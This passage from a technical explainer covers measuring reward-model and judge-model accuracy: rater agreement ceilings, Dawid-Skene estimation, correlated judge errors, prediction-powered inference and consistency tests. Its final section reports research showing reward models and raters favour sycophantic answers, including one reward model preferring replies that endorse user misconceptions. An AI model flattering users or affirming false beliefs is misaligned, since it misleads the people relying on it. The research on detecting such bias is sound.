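| Research reports | 71.4% | 71.4–82.7% | 65.7% |

The first two rows show the same reward model, from Stiennon and colleagues. Its accuracy fell by 8.5 points on the trained policy's summaries, but agreement between raters fell by about as much. The agreement figure in the second row is rough, with a standard error of 5.9 points. Still, the trained policy's summaries were most likely closer in quality and harder to rank.

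The formula assumes that raters judge independently. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and 65% to 80% of the time on those they had not. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, or researchers may have deferred to whoever was more confident. Either way, a ceiling based on labels made after discussion would be too high for a test that uses labels from people working alone.

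### Several labels per pair

Collecting four or more labels on each pair can show which of the two extreme cases is nearer the truth. Three labels aren't enough, because three raters are either unanimous or split two to one, and the agreement rate already determines how often each happens. Beyond four labels, the difference between the two cases in how votes split keeps growing.

| What raters do | Every pair divides raters 80 to 20 | 36% of pairs unanimous, the rest evenly split |
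|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 68% | 68% |
| Three raters are unanimous | 52% | 52% |
| Four raters are unanimous | 41% | 44% |
| Four raters split two to two | 15% | 24% |
| Ten raters are unanimous | 11% | 36% |

Suppose two raters agree 68% of the time and four raters split evenly on 20% of pairs. The ceiling must then be between 71.5% and 77.3%, a range about half as wide as the agreement rate alone gives. At the low end, raters are evenly split on about half the pairs and divide 92 to 8 on the rest. At the high end, they are unanimous on 23% of pairs and divide 70 to 30 on the rest. Thousands of pairs with one label each are enough to measure how often the reward model is right, but estimating the ceiling requires several labels per pair, so a developer could spend part of its budget on ten labels each for a few hundred pairs.

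Another method is to hide one rater's label and predict it from the majority of the others. No prediction can beat the ceiling on average, so the success rate gives a lower estimate of the ceiling. For the summaries in the first row of the earlier table, panels of at least three other raters predicted the hidden label correctly 74.4% of the time. If the pairs with enough labels were typical, this narrows the ceiling's range from 68.6–80.5% to 74.4–80.5%, so the reward model still had room to improve. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to graphic design images ranked by five professional designers. The method gave 74.1%, while a small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, so disagreement alone cannot explain that model's low score.

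### Why a model can beat a single rater

In the earlier case, where every pair divides raters 80 to 20, a randomly chosen rater agrees with the majority 80% of the time and with another rater 68% of the time. A model that always picks the more popular answer matches the majority every time and a single rater 80% of the time. It can do this without better judgement than the raters, because training on many people's labels averages out their individual quirks and the model applies the result consistently.

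Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who followed the same rule but made random errors, then trained a simple model on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator. On a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, the model's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.58. The model's agreement could still be higher when the annotators had different thresholds, but it could be lower when they used information the model lacked. Real reward models may well lack such information when, for example, a rater looks up a fact.

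Using the majority vote as the test label changes the ceiling again. If raters split 80 to 20 on every pair, the majority of three raters picks the more popular answer 90% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 80% to 90%. If raters are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling stays at 68% however many raters vote, because the majority on an evenly split pair is still random. Scores against majority votes therefore can't be compared with scores against single labels. More elaborate statistical methods estimate a hidden true label from several raters' answers, but they assume that such a label exists.

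### Careless errors, ambiguous prompts and differences of taste

Some disagreements are mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had two people rate each of a set of Korean answers on a five-point scale. The two ratings were within one point 84% of the time. When the gap was large, they often found that a rater had given several answers the same score after a very brief look, or had spent more than 1,000 seconds on one answer, when the average was about 150.

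Random labelling mistakes do more damage to a test than to training. If a reward model picks the better answer 90% of the time and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. In training, random mistakes partly cancel out. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, and the resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. However, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, so the gaps between the scores they gave to competing answers shrank.

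Even attentive raters can lack the knowledge to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an experiment in which the same raters labelled three similar batches of pairs. Their labels improved a reward model's score by 1.1 points when they had written guidance on each task, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models. More careful labelling can therefore remove some of the disagreement.

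Other disagreements come from ambiguous prompts. One user in HelpSteer2 asked the assistant to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both answers reflect reasonable interpretations of the request, and the raters couldn't know which one the user meant.

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten such causes and applied it to pairs on which raters had clearly disagreed, 50 from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

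| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Lists, headings and other formatting | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer, which raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that disagreement comes mostly from individual preference and less from rater error. The evidence for that is weaker than the percentages make it look. Three of the researchers assigned the causes by reading the pairs afterwards, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Their list of causes has no category for careless rating, and because almost any two answers differ in length, they could attribute a disagreement to length even if it began with a misclick.

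A more direct test is to show raters the same pair twice, some time apart. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing how often raters contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other, and notes that language researchers very rarely report the first figure. Suppose raters reverse themselves on 18% of repeated pairs and disagree with each other on 32%. If the reversals are random slips, each label has a 10% chance of being one, since $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Let $D$ be the share of cases in which two raters' settled opinions really differ. Then

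$$0.32 = 0.82\,D + 0.18\,(1-D), \qquad D \approx 0.22$$

Even if no rater made slips, the raters would still disagree with each other 22% of the time. This estimate can be distorted because a rater who remembers their first answer to a repeated question may give it again and look more consistent than they are.

The developer can correct raters' mistakes by collecting the labels again. If a prompt is unclear, the developer can ask the user what they meant, or accept a clarifying question as the best response. Collecting more labels won't remove differences in taste, but it will let the developer measure them more precisely.

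Deleting all the contested pairs from the training data can make a reward model worse. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The most accurate one learned from a set with the same mix of agreement levels as the original data. It beat the one trained only on the highest-agreement pairs, although the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs did worst. Removing contested pairs from a test set raises both the maximum score a reward model can reach and the score it gets, without improving the model.

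### Reward models that predict disagreement

Some reward models predict a range of ratings for each answer instead of a single score. When a standard reward model gives two answers equal scores, we can't tell whether raters find them equally good or have strong and opposite preferences. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models separated the answers about as sharply when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every rater's label, instead of only the majority's, did not solve the problem.

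Their alternative predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer's rating. For answers A and B, the difference in a rater's ratings then follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B\big)$$

where $\rho$ allows for raters' tendency to judge similar answers alike. A difference within 0.5 counts as a tie, and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. Take two pairs of answers whose means are equal. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If it has a standard deviation of 2, only 20% will call a tie, and 23% will strongly prefer each answer. An ordinary reward model with equal scores would describe both pairs in the same way.

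One of the two main ways to test such a model is to see whether it can pick out contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 when a small score gap was treated as the sign of disagreement. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a version that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The new model was no less accurate at predicting which answer raters preferred. But even the version that scored 0.65 gets about a third of these comparisons wrong, so a developer can't rely on it to find every contested pair.

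The second test compares predicted ratings with the spread of people's ratings. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that turns random noise into a score in ten steps, guided by the prompt and answer. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form separate clusters if some raters are likely to love an answer and others to hate it. Such splits seem common, since about 24% of HelpSteer2 answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

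For helpfulness, the model's predictions were closer to people's ratings than those of a baseline that predicted the same spread of ratings for every answer. On average, the model's predicted ratings would have to move 0.80 points to match the real spread, compared with 1.03 points for the baseline. For factual correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on the researchers' other two measures. The model also predicted separate clusters of ratings for 63% of answers that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of answers whose ratings were within one point of each other.

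Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct. If half of all people would rate an answer high and half low, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time by chance. Three to five ratings are too few to estimate the real spread of ratings for one answer, so these results support the model only on average. A stronger test would collect 20 or more ratings for each of a few hundred answers.

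Wang and colleagues also let their model abstain from the 30% of decisions it was least certain about, which raised its accuracy on pairs testing helpfulness from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer could send the pairs the model abstains on to people. But an ordinary reward model can also abstain when two scores are close, so the gain doesn't show that predicting a full spread of scores is necessary.

Training still needs one number per answer. That number can be the average of the predicted ratings, or the average minus some multiple of their spread. Subtracting the spread favours an answer everyone finds acceptable over one that some people love and others hate. When Wang and colleagues used this second rule to choose among 32 answers to checkable questions, accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 57.8%. The choice of rule matters more for questions of taste, because it determines how much a minority's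 dislike counts.

### One standard, or several

The simplest approach is to choose one standard and train raters to apply it. Stiennon and colleagues did this openly, defining a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". They wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions and gave them regular feedback. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

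A common written standard is useful because people can read and criticise it. It also makes raters interchangeable, so the majority of several labels is more reliable than one label. In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A common standard also suits questions of fact, since a rater's mistake about a date isn't a preference that the assistant should respect.

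*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues against the usual assumption that every item has one true label and that variation is noise. Suppose 70% of raters always want short answers and 30% always want long ones. A reward model that always favors short answers scores 70%, the ceiling for any model that treats all raters alike, but it is wrong every time for the raters who want long answers. A model given each rater's group could score 100%. The ceiling therefore depends on what information the model has about the raters as well as on how much they disagree.

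A majority standard also depends on who the raters are. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey for the summarisation project, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none was 60 or over. Most of an assistant's users might prefer different answers from the ones most of these raters chose.

Evaluations with a single winner can also penalise sensible ways of handling disagreement, such as asking a question when a request is unclear. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge model gave replies that asked for clarification an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for replies that covered several interpretations. In a small sample of contested cases from another benchmark, the reply that asked for clarification lost five times out of six. Some users would prefer the question, but developers get no credit for serving them when the test allows only one winner per prompt.

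Testing by group means reporting accuracy separately for each group of raters, so that a bad result for a minority isn't lost in a good average. This quickly increases the number of pairs needed, because each group needs about 1,000 for a margin of error near three points. The groups also have to differ in the preferences that raters disagree about. If a preference for short answers is equally common at every age and in every country, accuracy by age or country won't show whether the model does worse for raters who have that preference.

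Testing by person avoids the need to guess the groups. The developer gives the reward model some of a person's earlier choices and tests it on later ones, or tests it against preferences written down for individual users, as the benchmark Personalized RewardBench does. This works best for preferences about things like length and formatting, which were among the most common causes of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It is riskier for advice about a quarrel, because Cheng and colleagues found that people rated advice more highly when it took their side. A reward model could therefore score well on a personal test by learning to favour flattery.

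## Estimating accuracy when no single label can be trusted

Every accuracy figure so far is measured against human labels, some of which are wrong. A developer who doesn't fully trust any one source of labels can collect labels from several and measure how often they agree. The sources can be raters, judge models or reward models, since all of them can pick the better of two answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, a source that often agrees with the others is probably accurate, and the agreement rates are enough to estimate how accurate it is.

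### The Dawid-Skene model

The statisticians Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a method in 1979, with medical records in mind. Several clinicians may question the same patient and record different answers, and nobody can look up the true one.

Their model gives each item $i$ one unobserved true label $t_i$. Each judge $j$ has a table of probabilities $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$, the chance that the judge gives label $l$ when the true label is $k$. Preference pairs have two labels, "first answer better" and "second answer better", so each judge has two error rates. The crucial assumption is that once the true label is fixed, one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's.

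If we knew the true labels, we could count each judge's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could make a good guess at the labels. We know neither, so the method alternates between them:

1. Guess each item's true label from the share of judges who voted for each option.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and count how often each judge gave each label. This gives the error rates and the overall share $p_k$ of items whose true label is $k$.
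3. Use the error rates to revise the guess for every item, where $l_{ij}$ is the label judge $j$ gave to item $i$:

$$P(t_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,l_{ij}}$$

4. Return to step 2, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

Suppose the loop settles on accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75% for three judges, and the two labels are equally common. On one pair, the first judge prefers answer A and the other two prefer B. The first judge's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for A. The other votes give odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 1 for B, which multiply to 12 to 1. The combined odds are 12 to 9 for B, so B is the better answer with a probability of 57%. If the first judge were 95% accurate, its vote would give odds of 19 to 1, and A would be the better answer with a probability of 61%, although a majority vote would still choose B.

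### Three judges without an answer key

With three judges and two labels, a simple case needs no loop. Assume that the labels are balanced, that each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is better, that every judge beats a coin flip, and that their errors are independent. Two judges with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

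Now measure everything by its distance from chance. Write $b = 2a - 1$ for a judge, so that a coin flip gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1, and $c = 2P(\text{agree}) - 1$ for a pair of judges. The formula above becomes

$$c_{12} = b_1 b_2, \qquad c_{13} = b_1 b_3, \qquad c_{23} = b_2 b_3$$

These are three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the first judge:

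$$b_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Suppose the first two judges agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%. The values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Then $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64$, so $b_1 = 0.8$ and the first judge is 90% accurate. The same calculation, which uses no correct labels, gives 80% for the second judge and 75% for the third.

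The square root can be positive or negative, so we have to assume that each judge is right more than half the time. Judges that were right 10%, 20% and 25% of the time would produce the same agreement rates as judges that were right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time.

A developer can make some of the other conditions hold. Choosing at random which answer is called A and which is called B balances the labels. Showing the answers in an order chosen at random for each judge separately evens out any habit of favouring the first one, and stops judges with that habit from making the same mistakes.

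Accuracy estimates are less precise without trusted labels. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval around the first judge's estimated accuracy of 90% is about ±4 points, compared with ±2 points for 1,000 trusted labels.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The most important assumption is that the judges' errors are independent, and the developer can't ensure this by shuffling. If the three judges are as accurate as before, but the second and third tend to go wrong on the same pairs, so that both are wrong on 12.5% of pairs instead of 5%, their agreement rate rises to 80%. The other two agreement rates don't change.

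| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when the second and third share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Third | 75% | 75% | 85% |

The best judge now ranks last. With three judges, nothing in the data reveals this, because some set of three accuracies nearly always fits the three agreement rates. A fourth judge helps because four accuracies then have to fit six agreement rates, and a poor fit signals a problem. But if one pair of judges causes the poor fit, the data can't distinguish that pair from the other two judges.

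Errors that all the judges share are harder to catch. Suppose all three judges pick the wrong answer on the same 10% of pairs, perhaps because it sounds more confident, and behave as before on the rest. Their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 67.5%, but the calculation estimates them at 91%, 83% and 78% because it counts their agreement on the bad pairs as evidence of skill.

Judge models do share errors on about this scale. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judge models from seven developers 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, where the right answers are known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 between the second and third judges in the table. A standard formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ judges into a number of independent votes:

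$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8\times 0.44} \approx 2$$

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 92.7% of pairs. If the models had the same individual accuracies but made independent errors, the majority would have been right on 99.5%. The best single model scored 95.5%, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was.

Kohli also used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine models agreed on 319 and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the questions are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the majority of people isn't always mistaken. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

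Applied to the panel, the Dawid-Skene loop scored 70.7% on that set, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote, and it made no difference on RewardBench. We would expect this from the three-judge example, since the loop gives more weight to judges that agree with each other, whatever the reason.

Choosing judges from different developers makes their errors only somewhat less correlated. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. In each of the three most similar pairs, the models came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with 0.53 for the same developer and 0.34 for different ones. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt gave only about as much information as 2.6 independent votes, though the panel outperformed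 each of its members. The models in Kohli's panel, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest, so a developer should measure the correlation for its own judges, using a few hundred comparison pairs with answers it trusts.

Judges can also share a tendency to err in one direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on school pupils' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this leniency barely lowered their overall accuracy. If their errors were otherwise independent, any two of three such judges would agree 90% of the time, and the three-judge calculation would rate each of them 95% accurate, even though each misses three-quarters of the invalid feedback. The full Dawid-Skene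 model allows for different error rates in each direction, but with so few invalid items, it has little data to estimate the error rate on them.

A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever four models objected raised this to 31%. Jain and colleagues instead used human labels of five models' feedback to estimate how lenient each judge was. Their estimate of the share of valid feedback from another model was then off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. The human labelling took around 200 hours.

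### Items with more than one defensible rating

All these methods assume that each item has one true label. In the earlier example of the man whose sister owes him money, suppose raters judge whether the four-line draft, which never mentions the loan, is helpful. Suppose 40% think it plainly is, 30% think it plainly isn't, and 30% think either answer is defensible, depending on whether he wants to recover the money or reconcile with his sister.

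Most rating forms make the last group choose "yes" or "no". If they split evenly, 55% of all raters tick "yes". If they all give the draft the benefit of the doubt, 70% tick "yes", and if none of them does, 40% tick "yes". The majority answer can therefore change even when the raters' opinions stay the same.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the choice of a judge model. A judge model could represent the raters' mixture of opinions exactly but answer "no" whenever it is uncertain, and a test based on forced choices would mark it wrong. Another could fail to detect that both answers are defensible, answer "yes" 55% of the time by coincidence, and get a perfect score.

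One remedy is to let raters and judge models tick every rating they find acceptable. For the four-line draft, 70% of raters would accept "yes" and 60% would accept "no". These shares add up to more than 100% because some raters tick both. The developer asks each judge model repeatedly to get the same two shares, then measures their squared distance from the raters' shares. The judge that shares the raters' opinions has a distance of zero. The judge that matched them by coincidence accepts "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 45%, so its squared distance is $0.15^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.045$.

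Forced choices can't be converted into these shares afterwards. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' full opinions can be recovered only if the form has an option for every combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters know to use when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For preference pairs, a well-explained tie option is enough, which is another reason to keep ties in a test set.

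The study compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. It used each approach to pick a judge model, then measured how well that judge filtered outputs or estimated how many had some property, such as toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual forced-choice test performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with full sets of acceptable ratings.

That figure is a worst case, and it depends partly on simulated raters. The datasets contained only forced choices from humans, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of rates. When the rate was below about 20% to 30%, a forced-choice test did nearly as well, provided it compared the full spread of human and machine ratings and not just the majority. These experiments don't show where helpfulness ratings fall in the range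 tested. Rating a small sample both ways would show this, and in the simulations about 100 such items were enough to correct the rest.

### Whether a model can replace a rater

Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether a judge model would do the job at least as well as another rater, not how accurate it is. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The test needs at least three raters to label 50 to 100 items independently.

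The test sets one rater aside and, on each item, asks whether that rater or the model better matches the remaining raters. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats this rater if the data show, at the usual level of significance, that

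$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The developer repeats this for every rater, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them.

The choice of allowance can determine whether the model passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the model would replace crowdworkers and 0.2 when it would replace experts, because experts cost more. Suppose we compare the model with one rater on 100 items. The model matches the other raters better on 20, the rater does on 25, and they tie on 55. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.75 and $\rho^h$ is 0.80. If the comparison with each of three raters comes out like this, the model fails with an allowance of 0.1 and passes with 0.2, so the same labels would justify replacing the raters if they were experts but not if they were crowdworkers.

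Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. Its labels are the closest of the ten to those a reward model needs. GPT-4o did best there, but even when it reasoned step by step, it didn't beat enough of the experts to pass. Newer models might well pass.

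The original test needs the same raters to label many items, but preference data often comes from thousands of people who each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures agreement before and after. It repeats this many times on resampled items. The model passes if disagreement reliably rises by less than 10%. About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

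A reward model's choice between two answers is also a label, so a developer can put a reward model through either test. Passing means that the model is about as good as one more rater from the same pool. Calderon and colleagues warn that a model can pass because the raters it is compared with are weak, and they ask researchers to report how well the raters agree. A model that always predicts the majority's choice gets a perfect score, so the tests also reveal little about how well a model matches the minority's choices. Omar and colleagues found that a model could pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and they suggest running the test separately for each group.

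### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A judge model that fails these tests can still be useful if the developer knows how far off it is. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct an estimate based on a large set of machine labels.

Say the developer wants a reward model's accuracy against human raters. A judge model labels $N$ pairs, and raters and the judge model both label another $n$. For each pair, let $f$ be 1 if the reward model agrees with the judge model and 0 if not, and let $y$ be the same for the rater. The estimate is

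$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large set}} f \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{small set}} (y - f)$$

The first term is the accuracy measured against the judge model's labels, and the second is the judge model's average error. Suppose the reward model agrees with the judge model on 78% of 20,000 pairs. On 500 further pairs, it agrees with the judge model 77% of the time and with raters 71%. Using the judge model's labels therefore overestimates accuracy by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 72%.

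The correction removes the bias however flawed the judge model is, but the estimate's precision depends on how often the judge model and the raters disagree.

| Labels used | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | ± 4.0 points |
| With a judge model that differs from raters on 10% of pairs | ± 2.8 points |
| With a judge model that differs from raters on 25% of pairs | ± 4.4 points |

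In the last row, the developer would have done better to ignore the 20,000 machine labels. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the machine labels less weight when they are poor. With the best weight, the 500 human labels would be worth about 570 in the last row and about 1,100 in the row above it.

The last row is more realistic for helpfulness, because raters often disagree. Given the agreement ceiling for the InstructGPT data, even an ideal judge model would differ from a single rater on at least 16% of pairs. The best panel that Frick and colleagues tested in 2024 differed from Chatbot Arena's voters on 31% of pairs. Prediction-powered inference saves far more labour on questions where people nearly always agree.

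Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025, as Kohli reports, that no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model being evaluated. The usual saving is smaller. If a judge model and a reward model are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, the best correction saves about a quarter of the labels. If they are wrong on exactly the same pairs, the judge model always agrees with the reward model and saves nothing. A developer at the frontier is likely to run into this limit, since its newest model may be better than any available judge.

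The human-labelled pairs must also be a random sample of the pairs the developer cares about. Sending raters only the pairs that look difficult would make the judge model seem worse than it is, unless the developer reweights the results. The correction moves the estimate towards the raters' opinions, so any mistakes the raters make remain in it.

### Consistency tests and their limits

You can find some faults in a judge model without human labels. If it prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when B comes first. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it shouldn't prefer C to A.

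*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test built on these two rules. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge model sees each of the 15 possible pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. The first score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts contradict each other. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

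In the easy version, the answers come from six language models of very different ability. The hard version is closer to best-of-n sampling because all the answers come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Judge | Contradictory pairs, easy | Contradictory pairs, hard | Verdicts to change out of 30, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 39% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 6.7 |
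| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 8.9 |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% | 6.5 |

Comparing the students with the models is unfair to the students, whose measured inconsistency is about the same. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could remember an earlier answer. The students' figures therefore include disagreement between people, while each model's figures come from that model alone. Labels pooled from several people can be incoherent, which is still a problem for anyone who trains on them, but the figures don't show that individual students contradicted themselves on a third of pairs.

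If a correct ranking exists, the second score sets a minimum on the number of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have been wrong on an average of at least 4.1 of its 30 verdicts per hard question, or 14%, and could have been wrong on many more. Across 13 judge models, those with worse consistency scores also made more errors on questions from RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. SAGE is therefore a good way to screen out bad judge models, and a full run costs less than $7. It is much less reliable for choosing between two decent ones. For example, Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on the hard questions, though few people would consider it the better judge.

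Consistency is also easy to improve without improving judgement. A judge that always picked the answer that came first alphabetically would get a perfect score on both measures. Feng and colleagues cut contradictions by 16% by having judge models write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. If the criteria are bad, the judge model will still apply them consistently to all 15 pairs.

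An ordinary reward model also gets a perfect score, because it ranks the three letters the same way every time, however badly it ranks them. It scores each answer separately, so the order in which the answers appear can't affect the scores, and ranking answers by score can't produce circular preferences.

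## Errors that raters and reward models share, and how to test for them

A reward model can make the same mistakes as its raters, and a test against those raters' judgements then counts the mistakes as successes. Suppose raters choose the worse answer on 20% of pairs because it sounds more confident. A reward model that copies them perfectly scores 100% on their held-out judgements, although it chooses the better answer only 80% of the time. A model that always chooses the better answer scores only 80%, so the test ranks it lower. More labels from the same raters would only make this result look more certain.

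Measuring how often raters agree doesn't expose errors they share, for the same reason that it misses errors shared by judge models. The developer has to suspect a particular weakness and then look for it.

### Confidence, flattery and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

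Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), but this is weaker evidence because a model may sound more confident when it has a good answer. In a separate test on 900 answers, refusals lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

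Raters also seem to like answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from the data behind Anthropic's early assistant. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The team then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which a weighted sum of features replaces the score gap:

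$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. A developer can run the same analysis on its own labels.

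Another test used replies to 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the model's bias toward sycophancy, because the bare corrections explained nothing. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Everyday sycophantic replies are probably less persuasive than these, because a reward model picked each of these from 4,096 drafts.

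Agreeing with a user who is right is a good answer. To separate this from flattery, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to assess whether the user's claim was valid and to score how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

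| Who chose | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers for Anthropic's early data | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall lean towards agreement is weak, and among both groups of recruited raters it is stronger when the user is right. The pattern looks different in Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, so someone who defends their behaviour in a quarrel then votes on answers about it. That would fit the earlier experiments in which people rated advice higher when it took their side. But the three datasets also contain different prompts and answers, and a cell in this table could be based on little more than 100 pairs, which would leave its gap uncertain by about 14 points either way.

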